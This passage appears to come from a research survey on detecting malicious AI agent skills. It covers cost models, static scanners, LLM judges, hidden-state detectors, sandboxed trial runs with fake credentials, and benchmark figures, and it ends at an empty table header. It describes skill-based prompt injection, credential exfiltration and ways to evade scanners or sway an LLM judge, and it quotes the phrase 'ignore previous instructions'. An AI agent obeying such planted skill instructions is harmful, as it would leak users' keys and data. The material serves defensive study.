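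H in the formula is the average harm across every malicious skill the check catches, including those that would have found nothing to steal on a student's laptop. Surveys of company data breaches, such as IBM's annual one, measure a different average. They cover organisations that discovered a breach and could put a cost on it, and the costs typically include lawyers, customer notification and lost business. These surveys put the average cost in the millions of dollars, and using that figure for H would make almost any check look worthwhile.

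A breach figure is usable only with an estimate of how often a malicious skill leads to a breach, and the surveys do not measure that rate. If one malicious skill in 1,000 caused a $4 million breach and the others did no harm, H would be $4,000, and both checks in the worked example would cost less than the harm they prevent. If the rate were one in 20,000, H would be $200, and both checks would cost more than the harm they prevent.

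Estimating H from the work that a particular attack causes is more informative. Replacing a stolen key for a paid service may take half an hour, which costs $30 at the rate used above. That is far below $475, though the victim also loses whatever the thief spent. Wiping and rebuilding an infected computer could easily take a working day, which costs $480 in labour, so the more precise check roughly breaks even before counting any theft. For someone with $10,000 in a cryptocurrency wallet, the irreversible loss could be twenty times that labour cost. The case for checking is therefore strong for agents with access to wallets or a company's systems, and weak for an agent confined to a test account.

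An expected loss also doesn't show how large a single loss could be. An expected loss of $4 per skill can mean a 1 in 500 chance of losing $2,000 or a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing $200,000. A large company can treat the two risks alike, but a person whose savings are at stake may reasonably pay more than $4 to avoid the risk of losing $200,000.

### Who pays and who benefits

The calculation so far assumes that each check protects one user. When a marketplace checks a skill, everyone who installs that version benefits, so the relevant harm is the damage per installation multiplied by the number of installations. In the worked example, the check is justified if the average harm per installation is at least $19 for a skill with 25 installations, or 48 cents for one with 1,000. The listed skills that Holzbauer and colleagues found open to takeover on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads. Only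 755 of the 62,219 skills scanned on that site had more than 1,000 installations, so the largest savings come from a small part of the catalogue.

If 1,000 installers each run the check themselves, their combined expected cost is about $808, compared with 81 cents if the marketplace runs it for them. Almost all of that saving depends on the marketplace resolving its own false alarms. If it only displays a warning, users avoid the one-cent scan, but each must still spend $10 deciding whether the warning is right. The break-even harm is then about $470 per installation, no matter how many people install the skill.

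A marketplace still has reasons to warn users instead of reviewing or blocking flagged skills. Reviews cost it money, and blocking skills shrinks its catalogue and angers their authors, but it doesn't pay for the time users spend on warnings. ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of its 18,412 skills. Reviewing those at $10 each would cost about $86,000, while displaying the flags costs almost nothing.

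The harm from a missed malicious skill also falls mostly on users. If the marketplace bears only 1% of it, through lost business or a damaged reputation, the check saves the marketplace money only when the total harm per malicious skill exceeds about $47,500, compared with $475 when everyone's losses are counted. Publicity can quickly raise the marketplace's share. ClawHub introduced VirusTotal scanning after ClawHavoc had made news, when another campaign could have driven users away. This suggests that marketplaces respond to visible incidents and have less reason to look for thefts nobody has noticed.

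A missed attack can publicly embarrass the company that sells the scanner, while users deal with false alarms one at a time. The company may therefore set a lower threshold for flagging a skill than its customers would choose if they could see the total burden of false alarms.

Installers do not bear all of the harm either. When malware copies someone's chat logs, it also exposes the people they were writing to, and a stolen work password can harm an employer and its customers. Suppose a malicious skill would cost its user $300 and other people $400. A user who considers only their own loss will skip a check with a break-even harm of $475, even though the total loss of $700 makes the check worthwhile. An employer can partly correct this by paying for the check and requiring it, since many of the losses to others would fall on the company.

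A user who finds and reports a malicious skill protects everyone who would have installed it later, but receives nothing for the effort. It is easier to let other people install the skill first. But if everyone waits, nobody finds the malicious skills, so waiting works only while some people are careless or someone is paid to look. Marketplaces are well placed to pay for this work, and Holzbauer and colleagues consider even the more expensive repository comparison affordable for them if they cache results and prioritize new and widely installed skills.

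### The Gordon–Loeb model

Economists have a more general answer to how much an organisation should spend on security. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published the best-known version in 2002. In their model, v is the probability that an attack succeeds without further spending, and L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one. Spending an amount z lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v). The net benefit is

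[v − S(z, v)]·L − z

and it is greatest when one more dollar of spending prevents exactly one more dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that no finite amount removes it completely. They examined two families of functions that behave this way, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how productive the spending is. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss v·L, or about 37%.

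With a prevalence of 0.2% and an H of $2,000, the expected loss per skill is $4, and the limit is 37% of that, or $1.47. Truong-Le and colleagues' system is within the limit, at 81 cents per skill in the worked example. Cisco's scanner in its default configuration costs $5.50, more than the entire expected loss.

However, the 37% limit applies poorly to a single scan. Gordon and Loeb's organisation can adjust its spending and risk gradually, whereas a user either runs a given scanner or doesn't. A scanner with a recall of 0.85 prevents $3.40 of that $4 expected loss, so it is worth buying at a total cost of $2, even though that is 50% of the loss. Other researchers have also found functions that satisfy the model's general assumptions but for which the maximum is above 37%.

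The model also assumes a single period, an organisation that cares only about average losses, and a threat that does not change in response to the defence. In practice, attackers can test their skills against a public scanner before publishing them, which would lower its recall over time. The model also counts only the organisation's own losses, not harm to third parties. Its most useful lesson for skills is about diminishing returns, which the $39,000 and $27,000 thresholds in the worked example illustrate with actual scanners.

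### Whether late fixes cost 100 times more

Another general argument for early checks is the common belief in software engineering that a defect costs up to 100 times more to fix late than early. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation of this belief to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related works. Boehm's chart used data from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. One later report listed nine studies as support for the effect, but only Boehm's book drew on real project data. Most of the others were invented examples, exercises or figures without a traceable source.

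The belief has other support. Menzies and colleagues found nine sources based on real projects, some of which describe steep increases. Participants from Toshiba and IBM at a series of workshops reported ratios of 137 and 117 between fixing defects after delivery and fixing them early, but did not publish their raw data. Evidence against the belief includes a NASA centre where certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

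Menzies and colleagues tested whether defects take longer to fix when they are removed later. They analysed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged when each defect arose, when they removed it and how long the work took. The median time to fix a coding defect was 10 minutes in code review, 13 minutes in system testing and 16 minutes in acceptance testing. For requirements defects, the median rose from 13 minutes at the first review to 33 minutes in integration testing. The only statistically significant increase was for planning defects, from 8 minutes to 24 minutes when they lasted until the testing of individual components.

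These results count against a universal 100-fold rule, but most of the projects were small or medium-sized. All of them used a method that emphasises early reviews and was developed by the employer of two of the paper's authors. The data also end before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported large increases before delivery too, which should have been visible, but their data still cannot show what a defect costs once customers are using the product.

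The rule and its refutation have little bearing on malicious skills. A late defect is supposed to be expensive to fix because developers must redo the work they have built on it. Users delete a malicious skill instead of repairing it, and deletion takes as long after a month as after a minute. The serious harm comes from what the thief took in the meantime, which depends on how many people installed the skill and what their agents could reach. Multiplying the cost of an early scan by 100 would therefore not give an estimate of H, and the flat repair times in the 171 projects are no reason to think that H is small.

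The comparison fits vulnerable skills better, because their authors do repair them. Pinning a loose dependency probably takes a few minutes no matter when the author does it, much like fixing the coding defects in those projects. A working credential left in a published skill is also quick to delete at any time, but each new reader adds to the exposure, because anyone who copied the credential can keep using it until the author revokes it. A company that has built its procedures around one skill comes closest to Boehm's case, since it may have to rework all of them if the skill turns out to be unsafe.

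## Checks that read a skill without running it

Static checks range from looking up a file in a list to having a large language model read the whole skill. Simple checks cost almost nothing, but each tests for something narrow. More elaborate checks can take the skill's purpose into account, though they cost more and their results are less predictable.

A harmless, extended version of the invented skill meeting-minutes shows how the answers differ. Its author has added a script that posts the agreed actions to the team's online task board. The script reads the board's API key from an environment variable, a setting that programs on the computer can look up, and sends the key and the actions to the board's own address. The description mentions this, but the author forgot to update the allowed-tools field, which still lists only reading and writing files. As a precaution, the author has also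 added an instruction to SKILL.md that the agent should treat any phrase like "ignore previous instructions" in the notes as part of the notes.

### Hashes and publishers

A hash lookup computes a file's fingerprint and searches for it in a database of known malware. A match is almost conclusive. Its typical mistake is to miss malware, because changing a single byte changes the fingerprint and a new file isn't in the database. The lookup finds no match for meeting-minutes, which doesn't rule out new or altered malware.

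Scanners can look up known weaknesses in a similar way. NVIDIA's scanner checks the packages a skill depends on against OSV.dev, a public database of software vulnerabilities, according to *SkillSpector*, the guide in its code repository. Without a network connection, the scanner uses a short built-in list.

A publisher check examines the account behind a skill: its age, its other skills and any record of malware. It would have worked well in ClawHavoc once researchers had identified the first accounts, because one of those accounts had published hundreds of malicious skills. It fails when somebody takes over a respected account, as in the Axios attack, and it doesn't help distinguish honest newcomers from dishonest ones. Etteib and colleagues designed Locate-and-Judge to work without any information about the author, because people also receive skills through shared files and other channels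 that don't include this information.

### Declared permissions and actual behaviour

A permission comparison checks what a skill declares in its frontmatter or description against what its files can do. SkillSpector has four alerts for this. It rates an undeclared capability as high severity, a missing declaration or one that permits everything as medium, and a permission the code never uses as low.

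Guo and colleagues compare a skill's declared capabilities with its implemented ones and sort the results into four classes: a full match, over-declaration, under-declaration, and a mixture in which the two sets overlap but each contains something the other lacks. Their system, SkillProbe, extracts the declared capabilities with the help of text patterns. It finds the implemented ones by parsing the code and consulting a language model, then converts both lists to common names so that it can compare them. The comparison therefore takes at least as much work as finding out what the code does. A skill whose declared and implemented capabilities have nothing in common fits none of the four classes, although it would be the most suspicious of all.

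This check is good at catching a calculator that opens a network connection. Its false alarms typically come from careless omissions. Meeting-minutes gets an alert for undeclared network access because its author forgot one field, which most authors never fill in. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) cites a study that found defects in 91.8% of 138,133 skills. Defects that common can't identify the malicious skills. The paper also points out that nobody had systematically analysed how agents respond to such defects.

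A harmful skill can also pass when its description discloses what it does. The deployment helper that uploaded every credential file in a project was described as packaging the configuration files and sending them to "team shared storage". That description roughly matched its behaviour, and the harm came from which files it took and where it sent them.

### Text patterns and YARA rules

Pattern matching searches a skill's files for wording or commands that often appear in attacks. Regular expressions describe the text to look for, and YARA, a rule language that malware analysts use, describes combinations of text and bytes. SkillSpector's YARA rules look for known malware, cryptocurrency miners, hacking tools and webshells (programs that let an outsider control a web server).

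Patterns work well against attackers who do not hide their commands, such as those in ClawHavoc, who put harmful commands in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. The number of false alarms depends on how specific the patterns are. In the laboratory test by Etteib and colleagues, a strict set flagged none of 120 benign skills but caught only 4 of 21 malicious ones. *LatentTriad* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a different set as a baseline, which flagged all 5,830 skills in the paper's collection, half of them benign.

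False alarms typically come from text that mentions an attack without carrying one out. *skill-guard w Snyk Agent Scan*, the ClawHub marketplace page for a skill that runs a security scanner, reports a prompt-injection alert triggered by the skill's documentation, which quotes "ignore previous instructions" as an example of what the scanner looks for. ClawHub's own review, which examines the files without running them, classified the quotation as an example. Meeting-minutes would trigger the same alert, because its precaution contains the phrase it guards against.

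### Parsing code and tracing data

A parser converts a script into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its commands and their parts. A check can use the tree to tell an instruction to run a program from a comment that mentions one. It can also trace data through the script, a method called taint analysis. The check marks data from a sensitive source, such as a password file, follows it through any copying or encoding, and raises an alert if the data reaches a sink, such as a network call.

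In meeting-minutes, the source is the environment variable with the key and the sink is the upload to the task board. SkillSpector rates a flow of credentials to the network as critical, its highest level. The alert is correct that the key leaves the computer, but the check cannot detect that the task board issued the key and is supposed to receive it. The typical false alarm in data tracing is therefore an ordinary login to an online service.

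It misses attacks that involve no code, such as a plain-English instruction in SKILL.md to send the minutes to an outside address.

### What rules can separate

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, combined these methods and measured which attacks the combination could detect. Their scanner gives each skill five partial scores, for text patterns (s₁), unusual statistics that suggest encoded content (s₂), data tracing (s₃), unusual combinations of imported packages (s₄), and mismatches between declaration and code (s₅). The total is

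S = 0.15·s₁ + 0.20·s₂ + 0.30·s₃ + 0.15·s₄ + 0.10·s₅ + bonus

The bonus is 5 points if two stages, not counting the statistics, raise a signal and 10 if three or more do. Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand. Data tracing has the largest weight because benign code rarely takes a secret, transforms it and sends it over the network. Mismatches have the smallest because honest authors declare capabilities inconsistently.

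A skill with a total score of 25 or more is flagged. One that triggers only the text patterns can score at most 15, so it always passes.

The researchers tested the scanner on 2,000 marketplace skills they treated as benign and 266 malicious ones they had made, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills. A random malicious skill scored higher than a random benign one about 93% of the time. At the threshold of 25, the scanner caught 62% of the malicious skills and flagged about 5% of the benign ones. Results varied widely by type of attack.

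| Attack | Skills tested | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data to an outside server | 28 | 93% |
| Code hidden inside other data | 28 | 93% |
| Harmful commands in plain text | 29 | 83% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 42% |
| Downloading and running an outside script | 29 | 28% |
| Destroying the user's files | 11 | 0% |

The scanner missed all 11 destructive skills because they delete files with the same commands as an ordinary clean-up script. Whether a deletion is harmful depends on which folder it removes and whether the user wanted it removed. The sample is small, and a scanner that caught 20% of such attacks would still miss all 11 about one time in 12, but the use of ordinary commands makes a low detection rate plausible.

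All the prompt injections it caught contained blocks of code, and it found none written entirely in ordinary sentences. The 28% for downloaded scripts may matter most in practice, since malicious installers made up 34 of the 82 disguised skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed.

Chen and colleagues also scored the SKILL.md files, but not the scripts, of 138,133 real skills. The scanner flagged 1.75%. The researchers read the highest-scoring skills and found that most were legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and skills for authorised penetration testing. A high score mainly means that a skill deals with dangerous operations, so sorting skills by score puts many of the false alarms at the top.

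### A language model as judge

An LLM judge receives SKILL.md, usually with the scripts, and a prompt asking whether the skill is malicious. It returns a verdict or a probability, often with an explanation. NVIDIA recommends this kind of analysis for checking whether a skill's apparent behaviour matches its claims, and for finding overly vague instructions about when to use the skill.

A judge would probably pass meeting-minutes, because it can take into account that the description mentions the upload, that the key belongs to the service receiving it, and that the suspicious phrase is part of a warning. A thief could then publish a copy with one line changed to send the key to the thief's server.

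| Check | Harmless version | Thief's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Hash lookup | No record | No record |
| Permission comparison | Alert for undeclared network access | Same alert |
| Text patterns | Alert for the quoted phrase | Same alert |
| Data tracing | Alert for a key sent to the network | Same alert |
| LLM judge | Probably no alert | Alert, if the model notices the wrong address |

The three rule-based checks give identical results for the two skills. A user who has learned that the alerts on the harmless version are wrong has good reason to dismiss the same alerts on the copy. The judge model has enough information to tell the skills apart if the address in the copy looks out of place. If that address closely resembles the real one, the model also needs the task board's actual address.

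A judge's typical weakness is inconsistency. Guo and colleagues had eight models audit the 20 most downloaded skills on ClawHub with the same procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked nine of them for manual review, while GPT-5.2-Codex and Nex-N1.1 marked one each. The only skill all eight marked was nano-banana-pro. Nobody established independently which skills deserved the mark, so the strictest model may have caught the most real problems or just raised the most false alarms.

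The skill's author writes most of what the judge model reads, and could include text meant to influence its verdict. NVIDIA includes protections against this in the prompt for SkillSpector's model, but does not report how well they work.

Some uncertainty remains however good the model is. JFrog, which sells software-distribution tools, says in its documentation, *Scanning AI Agent Skills*, that its scanner reports behaviour as suspicious rather than malicious when it lacks the context to decide. JFrog's example is a skill that tells the agent to install another, unverified skill from GitHub, which may be a way to deliver malware or a legitimate requirement.

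### How three scanners combine the checks

Cisco, NVIDIA and Snyk each sell security products and offer a free skill scanner. The following descriptions of how the scanners work come from the companies themselves.

Cisco's Skill Scanner runs three analysers by default, none of which needs a network connection or a paid model, according to Cisco's *FAQ*. The *Skill Scanner* documentation lists them as pattern and YARA matching on all files, an integrity check on compiled Python files, and data tracing through chains of shell commands. Users can add data tracing for Python scripts, an LLM judge, a VirusTotal hash lookup for binary files and a Cisco cloud service. Cisco's blog post *Your Agent Trusts Things You Never Approved* lists Python data tracing and semantic review alongside the default checks, but users have to switch those two on.

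Cisco offers two ways to reduce false alarms. In one, a second language model reviews all the findings and removes those it classifies as false alarms. In the other, the LLM judge runs several times and the scanner keeps only findings that most runs report. With three independent runs, a finding that has probability p of appearing in each run is kept with probability 3p² − 2p³. A false alarm that appears in 20% of runs is therefore kept about 10% of the time. But a real threat that the model detects in 40% of runs is kept only 35% of the time, and a mistake that the model makes in every run always remains.

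Tests of Cisco's scanner have produced very different results. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, it caught 27% of malicious skills and flagged 3% of benign ones. In the sample of Etteib and colleagues, it caught 10 of 65 malicious skills and flagged none of the 13 benign ones. In the test by Truong-Le and colleagues, the default configuration caught 91% of malicious skills and flagged 55% of benign ones. The tests used different skills and may have used different settings or counted alerts differently, so a recall figure for this scanner is hard to interpret without knowing the configuration and sample used.

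SkillSpector looks for 64 patterns in 16 categories. Its first stage uses text patterns, parsing, data tracing and vulnerability lookups. An optional second stage uses a language model to judge context and remove false alarms, which NVIDIA says raises precision to about 87%. The company does not describe the skills it used to measure this. NVIDIA also claims high recall for the first stage, yet SkillSpector found only 13 of the 65 malicious skills in the comparison by Etteib and colleagues.

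The scanner turns its findings into a score of up to 100. A critical finding adds 50 points, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5, and a skill with executable scripts has its points multiplied by 1.3. A score above 50 produces the recommendation "do not install". By this rule, the key that meeting-minutes sends to its task board would be enough by itself, with 50 × 1.3 = 65 points. A skill without scripts whose text tells the agent to download and run an outside program would get 25 points if that were the only finding, and the recommendation would be "caution". (In NVIDIA's sample report, a skill with two high-severity findings scores 78 rather than the 65 this rule gives, so actual scores may differ.)

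NVIDIA's advice on what to do next is more useful to skill authors than to users. For an undeclared capability, it recommends updating the permissions or removing the behaviour. The meeting-minutes author could correct the forgotten field in a minute, but someone deciding whether to install the skill can only ask for the correction or go without the skill.

Snyk's Agent Scan relies more heavily on language models. *Securing the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Snyk, 2026) describes several specialised LLM judges that work alongside fixed rules and examine code and instructions together. They look for what Snyk calls toxic flows, in which an apparently harmless request can trigger a malicious action. Vercel, the company behind Skills.sh, calls the scanner whenever somebody installs a skill with its command-line installer. The results fall into critical, high and medium categories (Huszcza, *Introducing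 Agent Scan*, 2026).

Snyk claims that its critical-level detectors find 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and raise no false alarms on the 100 most popular legitimate skills on Skills.sh. The recall figure depends on how people found those malicious skills, since the scanner would naturally do well on any that Snyk's own tools had helped to find. The test on legitimate skills doesn't rule out a small false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 2% of such skills would still have a 13% chance of flagging none of the 100.

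Popular skills may also be easier to clear than the rest. In Snyk's study of 3,984 skills, about 534 (13.4%) had at least one critical-level issue, but the researchers confirmed only 76 as malicious. The other critical issues may include dangerous weaknesses as well as false alarms, but a user who blocked every skill with a critical alert would block several for each one confirmed as malicious.

### Locate-and-Judge

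Having a capable model read every skill in full is expensive, and the model can miss a short malicious passage in a long document. Locate-and-Judge tries to solve both problems by selecting a few passages for the model to judge. Etteib and colleagues reason that an injected instruction works only if the agent's model attends to it, so a small model's attention should indicate which passages to select.

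The program first splits a skill into headings, paragraphs, list items and code blocks. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, then processes the whole text with a prompt that asks it to understand the operational instructions and tells it not to judge whether the skill is malicious. The program reads the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones, and ignores any answer the model might give.

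For token i of the skill, the program averages the weights that the tokens at the end of the prompt give to it:

Aᵢ = (1 / (|L|·|H|·|Q|)) · Σ a(l, h, q, i)

Here L is the set of the model's last four layers, and H is the set of attention heads, the parallel units that compute the weights in each layer. Q is the set of positions at the end of the prompt, and the sum runs over all combinations of the three. A passage's score is the sum of Aᵢ over its tokens, so longer passages tend to score higher. The program sends the five highest-scoring passages, each with a little surrounding text, to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which estimates the probability that each passage is malicious. The program flags the skill if the highest probability exceeds a threshold.

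The laboratory test contained 21 skills with a planted attack. The planted passage had the highest attention score in only 4 of them, which is unsurprising in a document full of instructions. It was among the top five in 18 and among the top ten in 20. Counting suspicious keywords also found 18 attacks in the top five passages, but it found no more in the top ten, because a passage without keywords never became a candidate. The attention score in this test was adjusted for unusually strong weights. For the marketplaces, the researchers used the simpler sum given above, which takes less computation on long skills.

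The program flagged only 11 of the 21 skills, although the right passage reached the judge in 18 cases. At least seven misses were therefore due to the judge and its strict threshold. Without the locator, the same judge caught 10, so the test is stronger evidence that the locator saves money than that it improves detection.

In the scan of 134,934 marketplace skills, the researchers reviewed 359 flags and found 131 malicious skills, 80 dual-use skills, 27 false alarms and 121 disputed cases. The paper reports a precision of 0.83, which is 131 / (131 + 27). This leaves out the dual-use and disputed skills, which make up more than half of the flags. Counting the dual-use skills as correct detections gives 211 / 238, or 0.89, still without the disputed ones. If dual-use skills count as benign and all 359 flags are included, precision is between 0.36, if none of the disputed skills were malicious,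 and 0.70, if all were. This range is more informative than 0.83 for someone who has to deal with every flag.

Locate-and-Judge found 109 of the 131 malicious skills. When the same judge read every skill in full, it found 81. Both methods found 59 of the same skills. The difference was largest for the 82 disguised skills, of which Locate-and-Judge caught 68 and full reading caught 37. Full reading did better on short installers, because the program that splits the text for Locate-and-Judge often failed to separate the harmful command from its surroundings.

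The detector found 109 of the 131 confirmed malicious skills, or 83%, but its recall in the marketplaces can't be calculated without knowing how many malicious skills both detectors missed. A method that biologists use to estimate animal populations from two counts gives a rough estimate of the total. If the two detectors missed skills independently, the collection would contain about 109 × 81 / 59 ≈ 150 malicious skills, 19 more than the reviewers confirmed. But the detectors share a judge and probably miss many of the same skills, so the true number is likely to be higher.

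The comparison of Locate-and-Judge with SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner used only skills that had already been flagged. Of the 65 malicious skills, only 7 were not obviously malicious. Locate-and-Judge caught 4 of those 7, Cisco's scanner caught 1, and SkillSpector caught none. The comparison therefore provides only seven examples to support the claim that the commercial scanners miss most disguised attacks, though the claim may be true.

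The sample was also easy because most of its attacks were poorly hidden. When the researchers gave the judge three passages chosen at random, it caught 83% of the malicious skills, compared with 97% for the three passages with the most attention. Random passages would rarely reveal a well-hidden attack. Etteib and colleagues also exclude attacks located only in scripts from their main scope, whereas SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner have several analysers for them.

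Scanning so many skills at once let the researchers find five groups of malicious skills that used the same attacker's servers, although their authors seemed unrelated. Examining each skill alone could not have revealed these connections. Cisco's scanner has an option that looks for shared addresses and similar links across a collection.

### Detection from a model's internal states

A language model processes its entire prompt before it produces the first word of an answer. During this step, known as prefill, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, to represent each token in its context. LatentTriad, a detector by Yu and colleagues, uses these hidden states to judge a skill before the model writes anything or uses a tool.

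It takes the user's task into account along with the skill. A user who asks for a local backup has authorised the agent to copy project files to another folder, but not to upload them to a stranger's server. Rules applied only to the skill can't make this distinction.

LatentTriad extracts hidden states from three parts of the prompt. The declaration consists of the frontmatter, the title and the opening text, and the operation consists of the remaining instructions and the other readable files. The boundary is the last position before the model would begin to answer, where its state can reflect everything it has read. Three classifiers, trained on labelled skills, turn these states into probabilities of risk. One examines the boundary and another the operation. The third, called geometry, learns how the three parts usually relate in benign skills and measures how far a new skill departs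 from this. The final score is

s = max{p(boundary), min[p(operation), p(geometry)]}

and the detector blocks the skill if s is at least 0.5. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.4 and the skill passes, because geometry does not support the alarm raised by the operation classifier.

To test whether the models use this information, the researchers replaced the operation states in one example with those from a matched example in which only the object of the operation differed. This moved the later boundary state a median of 59% of the way towards that of the other example in Llama-3.1-8B, and 94% in Qwen2.5-7B. The strongest control replacements moved it 38% and 61%, so part of the effect comes from simply disturbing the states.

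Yu and colleagues evaluated the detector with seven language models on 5,830 skills, half of them malicious, from five sources. F1, which is high only if both precision and recall are high, was 99.0% to 99.2% across all skills. Giving each source equal weight lowered F1 to between 93.0% and 94.6% and raised the false-positive rate from just over 1% to between 8% and 11%. The figures across all skills are flattering because one source supplied 89.9% of the benign skills.

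When the researchers left an entire source out of the training data and tested on it, average F1 fell to 73.2%. This is the best available indication of how the detector would perform on a new marketplace. In a separate test that hid attacks across several files, the detector flagged 32% to 41% of the benign skills before the researchers rewrote anything to evade it. On artificial puzzles that required following arbitrary symbols from file to file, it did little better than chance.

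The three-part rule is not clearly the best way to use the states either. With each source weighted equally, geometry alone reached an F1 of 95.9%, compared with 93.9% for the complete detector. It flagged no benign skills but caught fewer malicious ones than the complete detector did. Yu and colleagues advise using separate data to choose between such rules, based on how many false alarms the user can tolerate.

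LatentTriad needs the model's hidden states, which companies that offer models only through an online interface do not normally provide. Someone could run a separate open model as a scanner, but its hidden states would show how that model interprets the skill, and the user's agent might interpret it differently. The detector also runs after installation, when an agent loads a skill for a particular task. To run it earlier, a marketplace would have to invent a plausible task for each skill without knowing what a later user would authorise.

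## Trial runs in an isolated environment

Someone who reads a skill can see that a script uploads a file, but can't always tell whether an agent would run the script or which file it would upload. Testers can find out with a trial run, which security researchers call dynamic analysis. They let an agent use the skill on a computer with nothing worth stealing and record what happens.

### The steps of a trial run

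Suppose somebody tests the thief's copy of meeting-minutes, which sends the task board's API key to the thief's server. The tester creates a container and copies the skill into the agent's skills folder inside it. Truong-Le and colleagues use Docker, a common container program, and run the skill's commands under an account without administrator rights. Deleting the container afterwards removes whatever the skill changed. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses a small virtual machine with its own operating system, which separates the skill from the host more strictly.

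The tester then supplies what the skill needs, here some meeting notes and a fake key for the task board. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) automates this step. A language model lists the tools and files that a skill might use, then writes a plausible task and prepares matching files and mock credentials. If the skill needs a service that the container lacks, such as Gmail, a dummy command replaces it and records how the skill tries to use the service.

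Next, the agent receives its task, which in *MalSkillBench* matches the skill's advertised purpose. For meeting-minutes, the task would be to produce tidy minutes. Truong-Le and colleagues give their agent more cautious instructions. It may try setup checks, dry runs and example workflows with dummy data, but must treat the skill's text as untrusted, skip anything dangerous, and note what it skipped and why.

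During the run, the system records commands, file changes, network traffic and system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file or connect to a server. The agent's own log is not enough. Bühler and colleagues point out that when an agent runs a script that reads a user's login keys and uploads them, the log contains one command and none of the files or addresses involved. *From Instructions to Exploits* describes a presentation skill with a mandatory "backup" step that sent the finished file to an outside server. The network record would include that upload even though the agent's log listed it as an ordinary backup.

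The tester also has to decide whether the skill may reach the internet. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports trials with outgoing traffic blocked so that no data could escape. However, a skill that needs to download its harmful part can't do so when traffic is blocked, so it may appear harmless.

### Fake credentials

Fake credentials, also called canaries or honeytokens, reveal theft without putting real ones at risk. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a simple version for agents such as OpenClaw. Each fake credential sits in a settings file where a real one would be and ends in six random letters or digits, which gives about 2.2 billion possible endings. After the run, a program searches nine output channels for its exact text. A match is almost never a coincidence,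 and it identifies the test the credential came from.

The fakes also have to look real. In the system just described, each one begins with "CANARY", which a program or model checking for fakes could recognise. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on decoys for companies, warns that even a correctly formatted credential can look fake if its names and settings don't fit the organisation.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of catching a thief who takes one credential at random and can't tell real from fake:

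P(detection) = k / (m + k) · (1 − β)

On a working computer with three real credentials and one fake, the chance of detecting a theft is at most 25%. A trial run has no real credentials, so if the skill tries to steal any, the chance rises to 1 − β, where β is the probability that the detector misses a fake credential when it leaks.

Accessing a fake credential doesn't prove theft, however. The scanner *SkillScan* flags a skill as malicious if it reads, copies or sends one. That rule would also flag a legitimate secret-scanning tool, which has to read credentials to find them, and the harmless meeting-minutes if its key were one of the fakes. SkillDetonate, a system that Bühler and colleagues summarise, reports a leak only when data derived from a fake credential goes to a host outside a trusted list. With the real task board on that list, this rule would distinguish the harmless meeting-minutes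 from the thief's copy.

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adds a control experiment. The system runs the same task with and without the skill, both in an ordinary environment and in one with a decoy chosen for the suspected behaviour. It discounts anything the agent also does without the skill. In the paper's tests, removing this comparison raised the false-positive rate from about 3% to 10%.

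Decoys can also be ordinary files. A skill called oura-briefing was described as asking for confirmation before deleting temporary files, and a scanner that only read the skill accepted that description. Li and colleagues put decoy files in the clean-up folder and gave no confirmation, and the skill deleted them. The trial showed that the description was false, but it could not show whether the author had lied or had forgotten to write the check. The benchmark nonetheless labels the skill malicious.

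### Observed and refused actions

A capable agent may notice an attack and refuse to carry it out. The records then show no theft, but the refusal is still evidence about the skill.

Lan and Xiao describe a skill called report-brief-sync, which was presented as a tool for summarising reports. The agent read the skill's files, found code for sending the agent's own login file to an outside server, and declined to run it. No network request took place. Their system labelled the result "harmful blocked", which counts as a detection. Its other verdicts are "harmful executed", "benign executed" and "uncertain". An agent using a less careful model might have run the code.

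Refusals are weaker evidence than observed actions, because the agent can misread a harmless instruction or describe an attack that the skill doesn't contain. Truong-Le and colleagues therefore adjust each suspicious pattern's score to the evidence behind it. A severe pattern, for example, starts with 100 points. If the agent only mentions the danger and nothing in the skill's files supports it, the score falls to 45 and a cap then lowers it to 25, below the alarm threshold of 35. If the agent refused a dangerous instruction that does appear in the skill's files, the score is 85. If the system records show the action, the score stays at 100. The researchers set these weights by hand and did not test how much the results depend on them.

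### The scanner benchmark in *The Devil Wears Markdown*

Truong-Le and colleagues collected 700 skills, 400 malicious and 300 benign. They used 560 to develop their system and choose thresholds, and kept 140 for the final test, 80 malicious and 60 benign. They always put exact copies of a skill in the same group.

The labels came from the original collections. Half of the malicious skills came from MalSkillBench and half from the monitoring company Datadog. Of the benign ones, 100 came from MalSkillBench and 200 from a public list of recommended skills, which the researchers did not check for security themselves. Some skills labelled benign may therefore be malicious. Every Datadog skill is malicious and every skill from the public list is benign, so a detector could do well partly by telling the sources apart.

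The benchmark covers three open-source scanners. Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor looks for backdoors in software packages. YARA ran with public collections of malware rules, and Cisco's Skill Scanner ran with and without its optional language model. For the configurations without a language model, the researchers set the threshold for a malicious verdict at 6 alerts for OSS-Detect-Backdoor, 11 for YARA and 1 for Skill Scanner.

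| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, out of 80 | Recall | False alarms, out of 60 | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
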